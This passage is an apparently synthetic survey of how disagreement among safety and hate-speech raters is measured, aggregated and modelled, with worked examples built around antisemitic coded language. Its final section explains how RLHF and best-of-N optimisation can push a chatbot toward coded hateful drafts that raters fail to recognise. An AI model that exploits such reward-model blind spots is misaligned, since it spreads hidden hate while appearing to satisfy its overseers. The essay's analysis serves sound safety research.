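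Some of these gaps come from differences in group size. White volunteers supplied about six hate speech ratings per post and Black volunteers about one. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six raters has a reliability of 0.8 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Replacing six raters with one would lower a correlation of 0.69 to about 0.49, so the gap between white and Black volunteers is weak evidence of bias. A similar correction narrows the language gap but doesn't close it, which makes sense because language affects what people know as well as what they value. Santy and colleagues give the example of a missed insult, "presstitute", an Indian term of abuse for journalists that American researchers would be unlikely to look for.

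### Two datasets built to preserve disagreement

More ratings per item make it easier to tell a difference between groups from a difference between a few individuals. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more than the usual three to five. They used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For one part of the dataset, 123 American raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. For the other part, raters in the United States and India gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations.

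Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a reply counted as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any of them. Two raters could therefore agree that a reply was unsafe for unrelated reasons. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts judged a conversation unsafe that the majority considered safe.

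Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* and found that race alone had no clear effect on ratings, but some combinations of traits did. For example, East Asian women were less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset that applies the same idea to image generators. Each of its 1,000 items is a prompt with the image a model produced from it. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, formed by crossing two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater judged about 50 items, for a total of 31,980 responses. Inter-rater reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24. But the researchers deliberately favoured items that had divided an earlier set of raters,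 so people probably agree more than this about images in general.

The differences between groups were real but small. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen white rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

Rastogi and colleagues also measured how cohesive each group was by dividing agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.04 for all raters aged 18 to 27, but almost 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. A researcher who recorded only age would have missed this group, the most cohesive in the dataset. Even so, if its agreement with outsiders is near the overall figure of 0.24, agreement within the group is only about 0.33.

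### Harm to oneself and harm to others

DIVE's raters answered two questions about each image: how harmful they found it, and how harmful others would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, compared the answers, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
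| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Every group thought that others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The gap between Black and white raters was 0.39 points when they answered for themselves and 0.19 points when they answered for others, so changing the question roughly halved the apparent effect of race. Asking raters to predict other people's reactions, as Suvarna and colleagues did with outside raters, will probably produce smaller differences between groups than asking for their own.

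Women and non-white raters were more sensitive to harm even in images that weren't about their own group. To test whether these raters were reacting to pictures of people like themselves, Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images from the comparison of women with men, and 200 images about race or nationality from the comparison of non-white with white raters. Both differences stayed almost the same.

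### Splitting a rating into its parts

Statisticians use multilevel models to separate the influences on a rating. A simple one adds them up:

rating = overall average + item effect + group effect + individual effect + item-by-group interaction + remainder

The item effect is how harmful raters in general find this text. The group effect is how much harsher or more lenient a group is across all the texts, and the individual effect is how much harsher or more lenient one person is than the rest of the group. The interaction is how much a group's view of this text differs from what the item and group effects predict. The remainder is everything else, including accidental errors.

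Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which race interacts with the content of a conversation. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters. Race had no clear effect across the dataset as a whole, but the history of lynching is an obvious reason for Black Americans to react differently to this conversation in particular.

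A gap this large in a single conversation could be due to chance, though. Even if opinion on a conversation were evenly split in both groups, samples of raters would show such a gap about one time in fifty, and there are 350 conversations in which it could happen. Homan and colleagues describe how to add an interaction that lets the effect of race vary by conversation, but their main models let it vary only with other traits of the rater and with broad features such as the severity of the harm.

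Coded language should also show up in the interaction, because knowing a code changes how someone reads only the few texts that contain it. Suppose 5 posts out of 100 contain an antisemitic code, and Jewish raters score those posts two points higher than other raters do. Averaged over all 100 posts, the difference is a tenth of a point, which a study could easily miss. Now suppose another 5 posts are Jewish in-jokes that outside raters mistake for abuse and score two points higher than Jewish raters do. The group averages are then identical, even though the groups differ by two points on a tenth of the posts. This may have happened in Goyal and colleagues' study, where the rater pools barely differed on average but split completely over certain comments.

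Scores on the racist-beliefs scale show a similar pattern. High scorers gave lower ratings to one kind of post and slightly higher ratings to another, so averaging over a mix of posts would understate the influence of their beliefs.

Even the interaction won't fully capture the effect of a code, because members of a group don't all know the same codes. In the invented example from earlier, 30 percent of Jewish raters and 10 percent of others recognise a code. If recognising it raises a rating from 1 to 4, the average is 1.9 for Jewish raters and 1.3 for the rest. The interaction captures this gap of 0.6 points. But the 3-point gap between people in either group who know the code and people who don't goes mostly into the remainder, where it looks like noise.

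A gap of 0.6 points is also hard to detect on a single text. Under these assumptions, a study would need about 60 raters from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, but the largest racial group in the 350-conversation part of DICES has 25 raters. DIVE has about 32 ratings per item, or roughly six from each ethnic group.

Rastogi and colleagues looked for images that one group would flag and everyone else would pass. They drew five raters from the group and five from the rest 100 times, compared the average scores each time, and kept the images on which the groups split in at least half the draws. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the rest passed. But when a group has only about six raters for an image, every draw of five picks nearly the same people, so the exercise can't show whether six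 other Black raters would have flagged the same images. It is better evidence that ethnic groups differ over bias in general than that they differ over any particular image.

### Are demographics a good enough proxy?

Several studies suggest that demographics are a poor stand-in for experience, though many researchers use them as one. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warn against inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Even if women on average rate posts as more toxic than men do, that average is little help in predicting how a particular woman will rate a particular post. When the researchers gave demographic information to models that predict each rater's toxicity labels, the predictions didn't improve significantly.

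Orlikowski and several of the same colleagues repeated the test with large language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Adding gender, age, race and education again made no significant difference, while training on a person's own earlier ratings helped by a fairly large margin. The study tested only those four traits, not religion or sexual orientation, which matter more for many codes.

The largest study of values is Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found English-language social media comments. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9 percent and differences between world regions for 0.7 percent. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Two of these concerns,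 Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination), partly explained the regional differences.

Lasting differences between people from the same country explain 39.5 percent of the variation, but these include age, gender and a habit of choosing high numbers as well as moral values. The measured effect of values was much smaller. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a five-point scale, rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive, and for Purity the difference was 0.05. Davani and colleagues give good evidence that country is a weak guide to an individual's ratings, but less reason to think that a short questionnaire about values would predict them well.

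How well demographics predict ratings also depends on the dataset. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that uses raters' demographics to select which of its parts predict their ratings. It outperformed the models it was compared with for every demographic group on a large collection of toxicity ratings, where traits such as age were strongly related to the scores. On the DICES conversations, where that relationship was weak, a general language model did better. The demographic model was also told which individual gave each rating, so its success can't be attributed to demographics alone.

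Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, accept that earlier research found individual behaviour and moral values more predictive than broad demographics. They still argue for using demographic groups, because collecting people's values or past behaviour is expensive and hard to do at scale, whereas a builder can cheaply ask for someone's age or country of birth before hiring them.

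The researchers searched more than a thousand records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both demographics and some measure of geography, including DICES, DIVE and Davani and colleagues' data. They fitted multilevel models to each. Adding demographics reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5 percent on average. Adding a rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries based on the World Values Survey, reduced it by about as much. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone still improved the model after they had accounted for demographics.

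Five percent is small, but Saakyan and colleagues also looked at how it could affect individual labels. They sorted countries into four quadrants, according to whether people there lean towards traditional or secular values and towards survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could test, roughly 10 percent of items were ones that only one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. For example, all five raters from one quadrant found a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church "Disgusting" offensive to some degree, while none of the eight from another did. If a dataset builder had hired nobody from the first quadrant, the comment would have been labelled harmless.

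The 10 percent figure is probably too high as an estimate of real cultural disagreement. Even if 30 percent of people in every quadrant found each item unsafe, the method would mark about 9 percent of items as culturally sensitive by chance, given five raters per quadrant. Under the stricter threshold that Saakyan and colleagues also tried, the rate falls to about 3 percent. DICES has many more ratings per conversation, so chance should matter less there, and its rate was 13 percent. But 107 of its 130 sensitive conversations were flagged only by the more traditional quadrant. Those raters may have noticed something specific in each conversation, or they may have been somewhat stricter about everything. The multilevel model treats the first as an interaction and the second as a group effect, but this method doesn't separate them.

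The two sides are partly answering different questions. Orlikowski and colleagues ask whether demographics predict what a known rater will say, and usually they don't predict it very well. Saakyan and colleagues ask whom to hire before anyone has rated anything. A weak predictor can still be useful for that, just as pollsters interview people in every region without assuming that region determines how anyone votes.

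Cost is a weaker objection than it looks, however, because Sap and colleagues' follow-up study replaced each attitude scale with its single most informative question, which takes seconds to answer. A better reason for caution is that hiring people for their beliefs comes close to choosing the labels. A builder who recruits only raters with low scores for racist beliefs can roughly predict how they will rate anti-Black posts. That may be the right choice, but it is an ethical decision about whose judgement counts. Recruiting by demographics involves such a decision too, though the resulting ratings are harder to predict.

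### Did anyone test whether raters knew a code?

None of these datasets includes a test of raters' knowledge of coded language. Sap and colleagues measured raters' attitudes, and Davani and colleagues measured their moral concerns. Santy and colleagues recorded native language, which is related to vocabulary but doesn't show whether a rater has come across "271".

DICES asked raters whether each conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic. DIVE let raters answer "unsure" if they lacked the background to judge, for instance because they didn't understand a cultural reference. Both measures depend on raters realising that they are missing something, and someone who takes "cosmopolitan" to mean "worldly" has no reason to suspect another meaning.

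Some of DIVE's prompts hide harm behind harmless words. "Red paint over man sleeping" produced a picture of a man who seems to be covered in blood, and 28 raters marked it as violent. But recognising the harm takes no special knowledge, because anybody can see what the picture looks like.

Newer methods for explaining disagreement can also overlook differences in what raters know. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide the causes of disagreement into mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. For each rater, they train a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, that a text may contain. Software decides which concepts each text contains, so this input is the same for every rater. Any difference between two raters' models should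 therefore reflect how they weigh the concepts, not which ones they noticed. This simplification is reasonable for a conversation about weapons, but two raters may label a dogwhistle differently only because one of them recognises it. The method could then record the other rater's ignorance of the code as tolerance of it.

A builder could test this directly with little extra work by asking raters, after they had finished, what a few of the terms meant. The list would mix real codes with ordinary words to catch guessing, and each person's answers would be added to the multilevel model. If the item-by-group interaction shrank once the model accounted for who knew the term, the groups had differed mainly in knowledge, whereas if it stayed the same size, they had disagreed about the harm.

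## Turning conflicting readings into training labels

Suppose 20 percent of raters know the history of "cosmopolitan" as a label for Jews. They all flag "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" as harmful, and no other raters do. Suppose also that the speaker does mean Jews, so the informed raters are right. Real raters who know the word's history might still disagree, as Krugman and Hazony did. But even in this simple case, the usual ways of combining raters' answers produce the wrong label.

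### Why more raters can make a label worse

If the builder asks one rater chosen at random, the sentence has a 20 percent chance of being labelled harmful. With a majority vote, the chance falls to 10.4 percent for three raters, 5.8 percent for five and about 1 percent for eleven. A majority is more reliable than a single rater only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Here each rater is four times as likely to be wrong as right, so paying for more raters makes the correct label less likely.

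Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found the same effect when they asked art professionals to price unfamiliar works. Most art is cheap, so the professionals tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time.

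Voting also makes labels inconsistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that when different raters see different posts, the same phrase can be labeled hateful in one post and harmless in another. With three raters per post, about one in ten coded uses of "cosmopolitan" would get a "harmful" label, so a model trained on those labels would mostly learn that the code is harmless.

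A builder who worries about missing codes can require fewer votes. Suppose that each rater also flags 5 percent of harmless posts by mistake, and that 50 posts in every 1,000 are coded. With five raters per post, the results would be:

| Votes needed to flag a post | Coded posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Correct and wrong flags per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.1% | 3 correct, 1 wrong |
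| Two of five | 26% | 2.3% | 13 correct, 21 wrong |
| One of five | 67% | 23% | 34 correct, 215 wrong |

Counting votes gives an informed flag the same weight as a slip, so no threshold separates the two well.

### Weighting raters by how often they agree

Some builders give more weight to raters who seem reliable. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works without an answer key. As Xu and Jurgens explain, it assumes that each post has one true but hidden label and that raters who depart from it are making errors. It looks for the error rates that make the observed answers most likely:

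maximise Σᵢ log Σ_z P(z) × Πⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

In this formula, yᵢⱼ is rater *j*'s answer for post *i*, z is a possible true label, and aⱼ stands for rater *j*'s error rates. The computer usually starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to re-estimate the labels and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

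Suppose ten people rate the same 1,000 posts, and two of them know the code. Of the posts, 100 are openly abusive, 50 are coded and 850 are harmless. Every rater flags 90 percent of the openly abusive posts and 5 percent of the harmless ones, but only the two informed raters flag the coded posts. The majority vote therefore labels the coded posts harmless, which makes the informed raters look careless. They seem to have wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the posts labeled harmless, compared with about 5 percent for everyone else.

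From then on, the method gives a flag from an informed rater about half as much weight as a flag from anyone else. When only the two informed raters flag a post, it puts the probability of harm below one in a million, and further rounds don't change this. A builder who drops raters for disagreeing too often makes the same mistake, but gives their flags no weight at all.

The method can sometimes do better, because it also accounts for which raters agree. If the dataset had contained no open abuse, the method might have identified the two experts because they kept flagging the same 50 posts. But in most crowdsourced datasets, only a few raters from a large pool label each post. With five raters per post, two or more informed raters would see a coded post only 26 percent of the time.

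Xu and Jurgens also describe NUTMEG, a 2025 method that estimates labels separately for each demographic group. This should help when a group mostly agrees, but not when only a minority of the group knows the code.

### Asking raters to predict one another

Prelec and colleagues propose a rule that can select an informed minority's answer over the majority's. The builder asks each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted on average.

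The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so it wins even though it is the minority answer.

Suppose the informed raters guess that 22 percent of people will flag the "cosmopolitan" sentence, while the other raters guess 5 percent, the usual rate of mistakes. The average prediction is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 5, or 8.4 percent. Because 20 percent actually flag it, more than predicted, the rule labels the sentence "harmful."

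This works because 20 percent of raters would flag a coded sentence and only 5 percent would flag a harmless one, even though "harmless" would win an ordinary vote in both cases. Raters who aren't sure which kind of sentence they are looking at should predict a share somewhere in between. The real share of flags will then be above the average prediction if the sentence is coded and below it if the sentence is harmless. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always selects the answer best supported by the evidence when people reason this way and know both rates.

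They also prove that no method can guarantee this using only votes and people's confidence in them. Confidence would be a poor guide to coded language anyway, because raters who miss a code rarely feel unsure.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, the only study that used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For 81 percent of the general knowledge questions, the workers' average prediction fell between 40 and 60 percent, which left the rule little chance to overturn the majority.

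This is a warning for dataset builders, who often hire the same kind of workers. If a third of the uninformed raters in the example guessed 50 percent instead of 5, the average prediction would rise to just over 20 percent and the flag would lose. It would also lose if the informed raters assumed the code was common knowledge and predicted, on average, that more than 80 percent of people would flag the sentence.

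The rule can also favour a minority that is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of raters consider any mention of bankers antisemitic and expect 10 percent of people to agree with them, while everyone else expects only 2 percent to flag such a post. The average prediction is 2.4 percent, below the actual 5 percent, so the rule would label a post about bankers and interest rates antisemitic. An organised group could produce the same result on purpose by falsely predicting that few people will share its answer. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents under a scheme that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

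Nobody seems to have tried the rule on coded language. A trial would need only one extra question per post and enough innocent uses of each term to reveal false alarms. Annotators should be asked whether the post uses the coded meaning, because that is something a person can know or not know. If they are asked whether the post is harmful, a judgement isn't more likely to be right just because it is more common than people expected.

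### Whose views a majority vote removes

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination and concludes that it typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. This claim is stronger than the rating studies support for whole datasets, since they mostly found small average differences between groups. It fits better for the posts on which groups split. The people outvoted on the "cosmopolitan" sentence also needn't belong to any one demographic group, because they share knowledge of a word's history.

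Oesterling and colleagues looked for the views that majority voting removes from DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations with more than a hundred ratings each. For each demographic group, they trained a simple model on the group's own majority label and compared it with a model of the overall majority. For most groups, they found distinct rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules explained fewer of the disagreements with the overall majority among women, white raters, college graduates and the youngest raters. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority already reflected much of their opinion.

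The researchers suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's model, so that it flags anything any group considers harmful. This would recover some missed harm. But the added rules can only make a text count as more harmful, so they can't correct amplified harm. If gay raters accept a friendly use of a slur but another group has a rule against it, the combined model will flag it. In effect, the proposal applies the one-vote-of-five rule to groups instead of individuals, and would have the same problem with false alarms.

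### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

Perspectivism is the practice of keeping raters' differing labels as data instead of reducing them to one answer. The simplest version uses soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer. The "cosmopolitan" sentence gets 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.8 for "harmless". The model takes the text as its input and outputs its own estimate of each share. Training then minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, where p is the raters' share for an answer and q is the model's:

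loss = −Σ p × log q

The loss is lowest when the model also outputs 0.2 and 0.8. Extra raters now help, because they bring the recorded share closer to 0.2 instead of removing the minority's reading from the label. With only three raters, though, 51 percent of such sentences would still get no flags.

A soft label also doesn't show who disagreed. A slightly rude post that one person in five dislikes gets the same 0.2 as a dogwhistle that one person in five recognises. For this reason, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers usually need to know who disagrees and why, not just how many people do.

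### One output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept the raters separate. The input is still only the text. A shared language model turns it into a list of 768 numbers, and a small extra layer for each rater turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label. Since each rater has labelled only some of the posts, the loss adds up the errors on the labels that exist:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ error(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

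Here pⱼ(xᵢ) is the prediction of rater *j*'s label for post xᵢ, and the inner sum covers only the raters who labelled that post. The error is usually cross-entropy.

The researchers tested a model with a separate output for each rater on 27,665 posts from Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. It predicted the majority label slightly better than an ordinary model trained on the majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. But its final answer was a majority vote of the 18 predicted labels. If only four of the 18 raters know a code, the vote still comes out as "harmless", even if the model predicts every rater's label correctly.

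Testing against the majority can also penalise a model for noticing what only a minority of raters noticed. One post in the collection pretended to be shocked at "a jew defending another jew". A third of its raters called it hateful, and the model did so in 56 percent of its outputs. Because most raters had not called it hateful, the model's answer counted as a mistake.

For coded language, the spread of the model's outputs is more useful than the majority answer. The researchers measured spread by multiplying the share of outputs that were "hateful" by the share that were not, so the maximum is 0.25. Spread averaged 0.170 when the majority answer was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. The "cosmopolitan" sentence would score 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so a builder could send it to a person for review. This works only if the model has learned which raters react to the code.

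### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the developer decide whose predicted answers count. Their model predicts the toxicity score, from 0 to 4, that a given rater would assign to a comment, using the comment, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. The developer then describes a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset and combines their predicted scores. It repeats this for many juries of the same composition and returns the median verdict.

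A jury's makeup can also vary with the topic. In one scenario from the paper, a news site reserves four jury seats for members of whichever group an article is about.

In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members that the original dataset implied, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed the classification of 14 percent of comments. This is good evidence that the choice of reader matters, though it doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

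A developer might seat twelve Jewish jurors to judge the "cosmopolitan" sentence. But if only 30 percent of Jewish raters know the code, a typical jury will have three or four members who flag the sentence, and a yes-or-no vote will still come out "harmless". The developer needs jurors who know the code, but the dataset doesn't record which raters do. The model can't easily infer this from past labels either, because most of the 17,280 raters labelled only about 20 comments each. If one comment in 100 were coded, about 82 percent of those raters would never have seen one.

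The method may also depend heavily on having training data from the raters whose labels it predicts. When Xu and colleagues compared several systems, jury learning was often among the second-best, but it did much worse on the toxicity comments that Gordon and colleagues had used. This may be partly because only 40 percent of the raters in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85 percent in the other four datasets.

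### Predicting the target group's answer

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that automatically chooses whose reading to use. One model generates the name of the group a text might harm. Another, again trained to minimise squared error, predicts a rater's score from the text and a written description of the rater's background and online experience. The system then predicts the scores of raters who belong to the named group. Its predictions of that group's average score were off by 0.59 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.76 for a model with no information about the raters.

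The researchers also tried to reduce how much personal information the system needs. A rater's race, social media use, and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem were enough to match the accuracy they got from full demographic details. No single fact about a rater improved accuracy much over using the text alone.

With coded language, the system is most likely to fail when identifying the target. The researchers checked 100 comments by hand and found that the model identified exactly the right groups 58 percent of the time, and at least one right group 81 percent of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial, and nearly a quarter were religious. The model could identify Jews as the target of the "cosmopolitan" sentence only if it had already learned the code, and without that identification the system would never look up the Jewish raters.

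Fleisig and colleagues warn that predicted opinions are no substitute for hiring people from the groups concerned. They suggest using the predictions to find posts where a community's own answers would be most valuable.

### Do the models learn what the minority thinks?

A model can score well overall without learning anything about the minority. If it predicts "harmless" for everyone who rates the "cosmopolitan" sentence, it is right for 80 percent of the raters but wrong for every rater who knows the code. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) notes that an ordinary model trained on majority labels can beat a perspectivist one on items where most raters agree, which make up a large part of existing perspectivist datasets.

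A classifier's average score can differ widely from how well it matches individual raters. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxic-comment classifier that had an AUC of 0.95 on the usual measure. Its AUC fell to 0.73 once the researchers properly accounted for the labels of people outside the majority.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). For each rater, they calculated how often others who rated the same texts gave a different answer. The algorithms predicted frequent dissenters' answers less accurately. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the mean squared error by about 2.5 percent of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference.

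That is discouraging for anyone who hopes these models will preserve an informed minority's view. But a careless rater also disagrees with everyone and is hard to predict, and the study doesn't separate carelessness from principled or informed dissent. Its result about the number of labels is also only a correlation. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of data per rater matters, at least when each rater has a separate output. On a collection of posts labelled for six emotions, their model beat the ordinary one on only two. After they removed raters with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, though the differences were small.

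*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, which compared methods from 15 teams on shared data. It had two tasks, predicting the share of raters who chose each label and predicting each individual rater's label. The system that won both gave a large language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as possible. Those examples improved its predictions a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference, which fits what Orlikowski and colleagues found. The three best systems predicted individual answers first, then calculated the shares from them.

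Some of the margins were small. On the irony dataset, the winner got 28.9 percent of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, but not hate speech, which the 2023 competition had included. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new rater's labels.

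Written explanations may be more promising. A rater who explains a flag by writing "this is an old word for Jews" shows that they know the code, which isn't clear from a label alone. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained a system to produce each rater's explanation as well as the label. Its F1 score was 93.9, compared with 70.5 for an earlier system without explanations. However, the data came from only four raters, who judged whether one sentence followed from another. A written explanation can also reveal the label, so a builder would need to test such a system on posts that nobody has explained yet.

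Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works on learning from disagreement and found that the most successful methods use "partial pooling", in which the model learns about each rater partly from that rater's labels and partly from everyone else's. This helps when a rater has supplied few labels. It could misrepresent a rater who knows a rare code, though, because the model will fill the gaps in that person's record with the habits of people who don't know it. Xu and Jurgens also found that researchers seldom model how instructions or ambiguous texts cause disagreement, and that most fairness tests measure gaps between groups without specifying what result would be fair.

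### The system still has to act

A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and a soft label of 0.2 doesn't settle which. If the developer removes posts that score above 0.5, the result is the same as a majority vote. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removes the "cosmopolitan" sentence, but also many rude but harmless posts. Critics can fairly say that perspectivism postpones the decision without making it easier.

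Gordon and colleagues reply that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so developers are always choosing whose view to follow. A jury makes explicit the choice that a majority vote hides. A developer could be just as open about a majority vote by publishing who the raters were and how their votes counted. But keeping each rater's labels separate also lets a critic rerun the system with another jury and count how many decisions change, which is impossible once the developer has discarded the dissenting labels.

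An explicit choice can still be a bad one. A developer could keep trying juries until one gave convenient verdicts, and Gordon and colleagues say only that their method represents progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The developer can also choose only from the people the dataset's builder hired, using only the facts the builder recorded about them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending disputed posts to human moderators, who can look at the context but must also choose whose reading to follow.

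The reply works best for differences of judgement. When informed gay raters split over a friendly slur, the split accurately describes what they think, and the developer has to decide what to do about it. The 0.2 for the "cosmopolitan" sentence instead measures how many raters know the word's history. Choosing a threshold for that number would mean deciding how many people must know a code before it counts.

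For that sentence, a builder would do better to explain the coded meaning to the raters and collect their answers again. If the builder records each rater's new answer separately, the developer can choose among readers who all know what the word can mean.

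## How the labels shape reward models

To train a reward model, developers usually have raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a campaign speech about factory closures. One draft blames "executives who moved the work abroad". The other is livelier and blames "cosmopolitans with no loyalty to this country", a coded reference to Jews. A rater who doesn't know the code will probably choose on style.

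### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Solving for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

P / (1 − P) is the odds that a rater prefers A, so the gap between the two rewards is the log-odds. If a response wins half its comparisons with another, their rewards are equal. If it wins three quarters, its reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change how likely those choices are, because that depends only on the gaps.

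Suppose 10 percent of raters recognise the code and always reject the coded draft, while the other 90 percent prefer it 60 percent of the time for its style. The coded draft then wins 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, of its comparisons with the plain draft, so its reward advantage is log(0.54 / 0.46), or 0.16. If no raters knew the code, the advantage would be 0.41. The informed raters therefore shrink it by more than half. It disappears only when about 17 percent of raters recognise the code, which lowers the coded draft's win rate to 50 percent.

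In one way this is better than a majority vote, because the informed raters affect the result. But two harmless drafts, one slightly better written, could produce the same gap of 0.16, so the gap doesn't show that a tenth of the raters objected to one draft's meaning.

### How further training exploits the error

The language model next learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this step can magnify a bias in the raters' choices. Developers typically maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

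new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and a weaker penalty means a higher β. Suppose the original model writes the coded draft 5 percent of the time and the plain one otherwise, and β is 10:

| Raters who know the code | Coded draft's win rate | Its reward advantage | Coded drafts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 75% |
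| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 21% |
| 17% | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 30% | 42% | −0.32 | 0.2% |

A seemingly negligible reward advantage makes the coded draft four times as common. If β is 20, that draft appears 57 percent of the time.

In best-of-N, another common method, the size of the advantage doesn't matter. The language model writes N drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If coded drafts always score slightly higher, the system returns a coded draft whenever at least one of the N is coded. That happens 56 percent of the time with 16 drafts and 96 percent of the time with 64.

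Real coded responses would vary in how many raters recognise them. Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimisation depends on the average reward of the responses with the unwanted trait, whereas under strong optimisation a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose nine coded drafts in ten use an obscure code and win 54 percent of their comparisons with plain drafts, while the tenth uses a familiar code and loses 95 percent. The average reward advantage of coded drafts is then about −0.15, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. Strong optimisation, at a β of 10, almost eliminates the familiar code but raises the odds of an obscure code against a plain draft fivefold, so it would favour the codes that raters miss.

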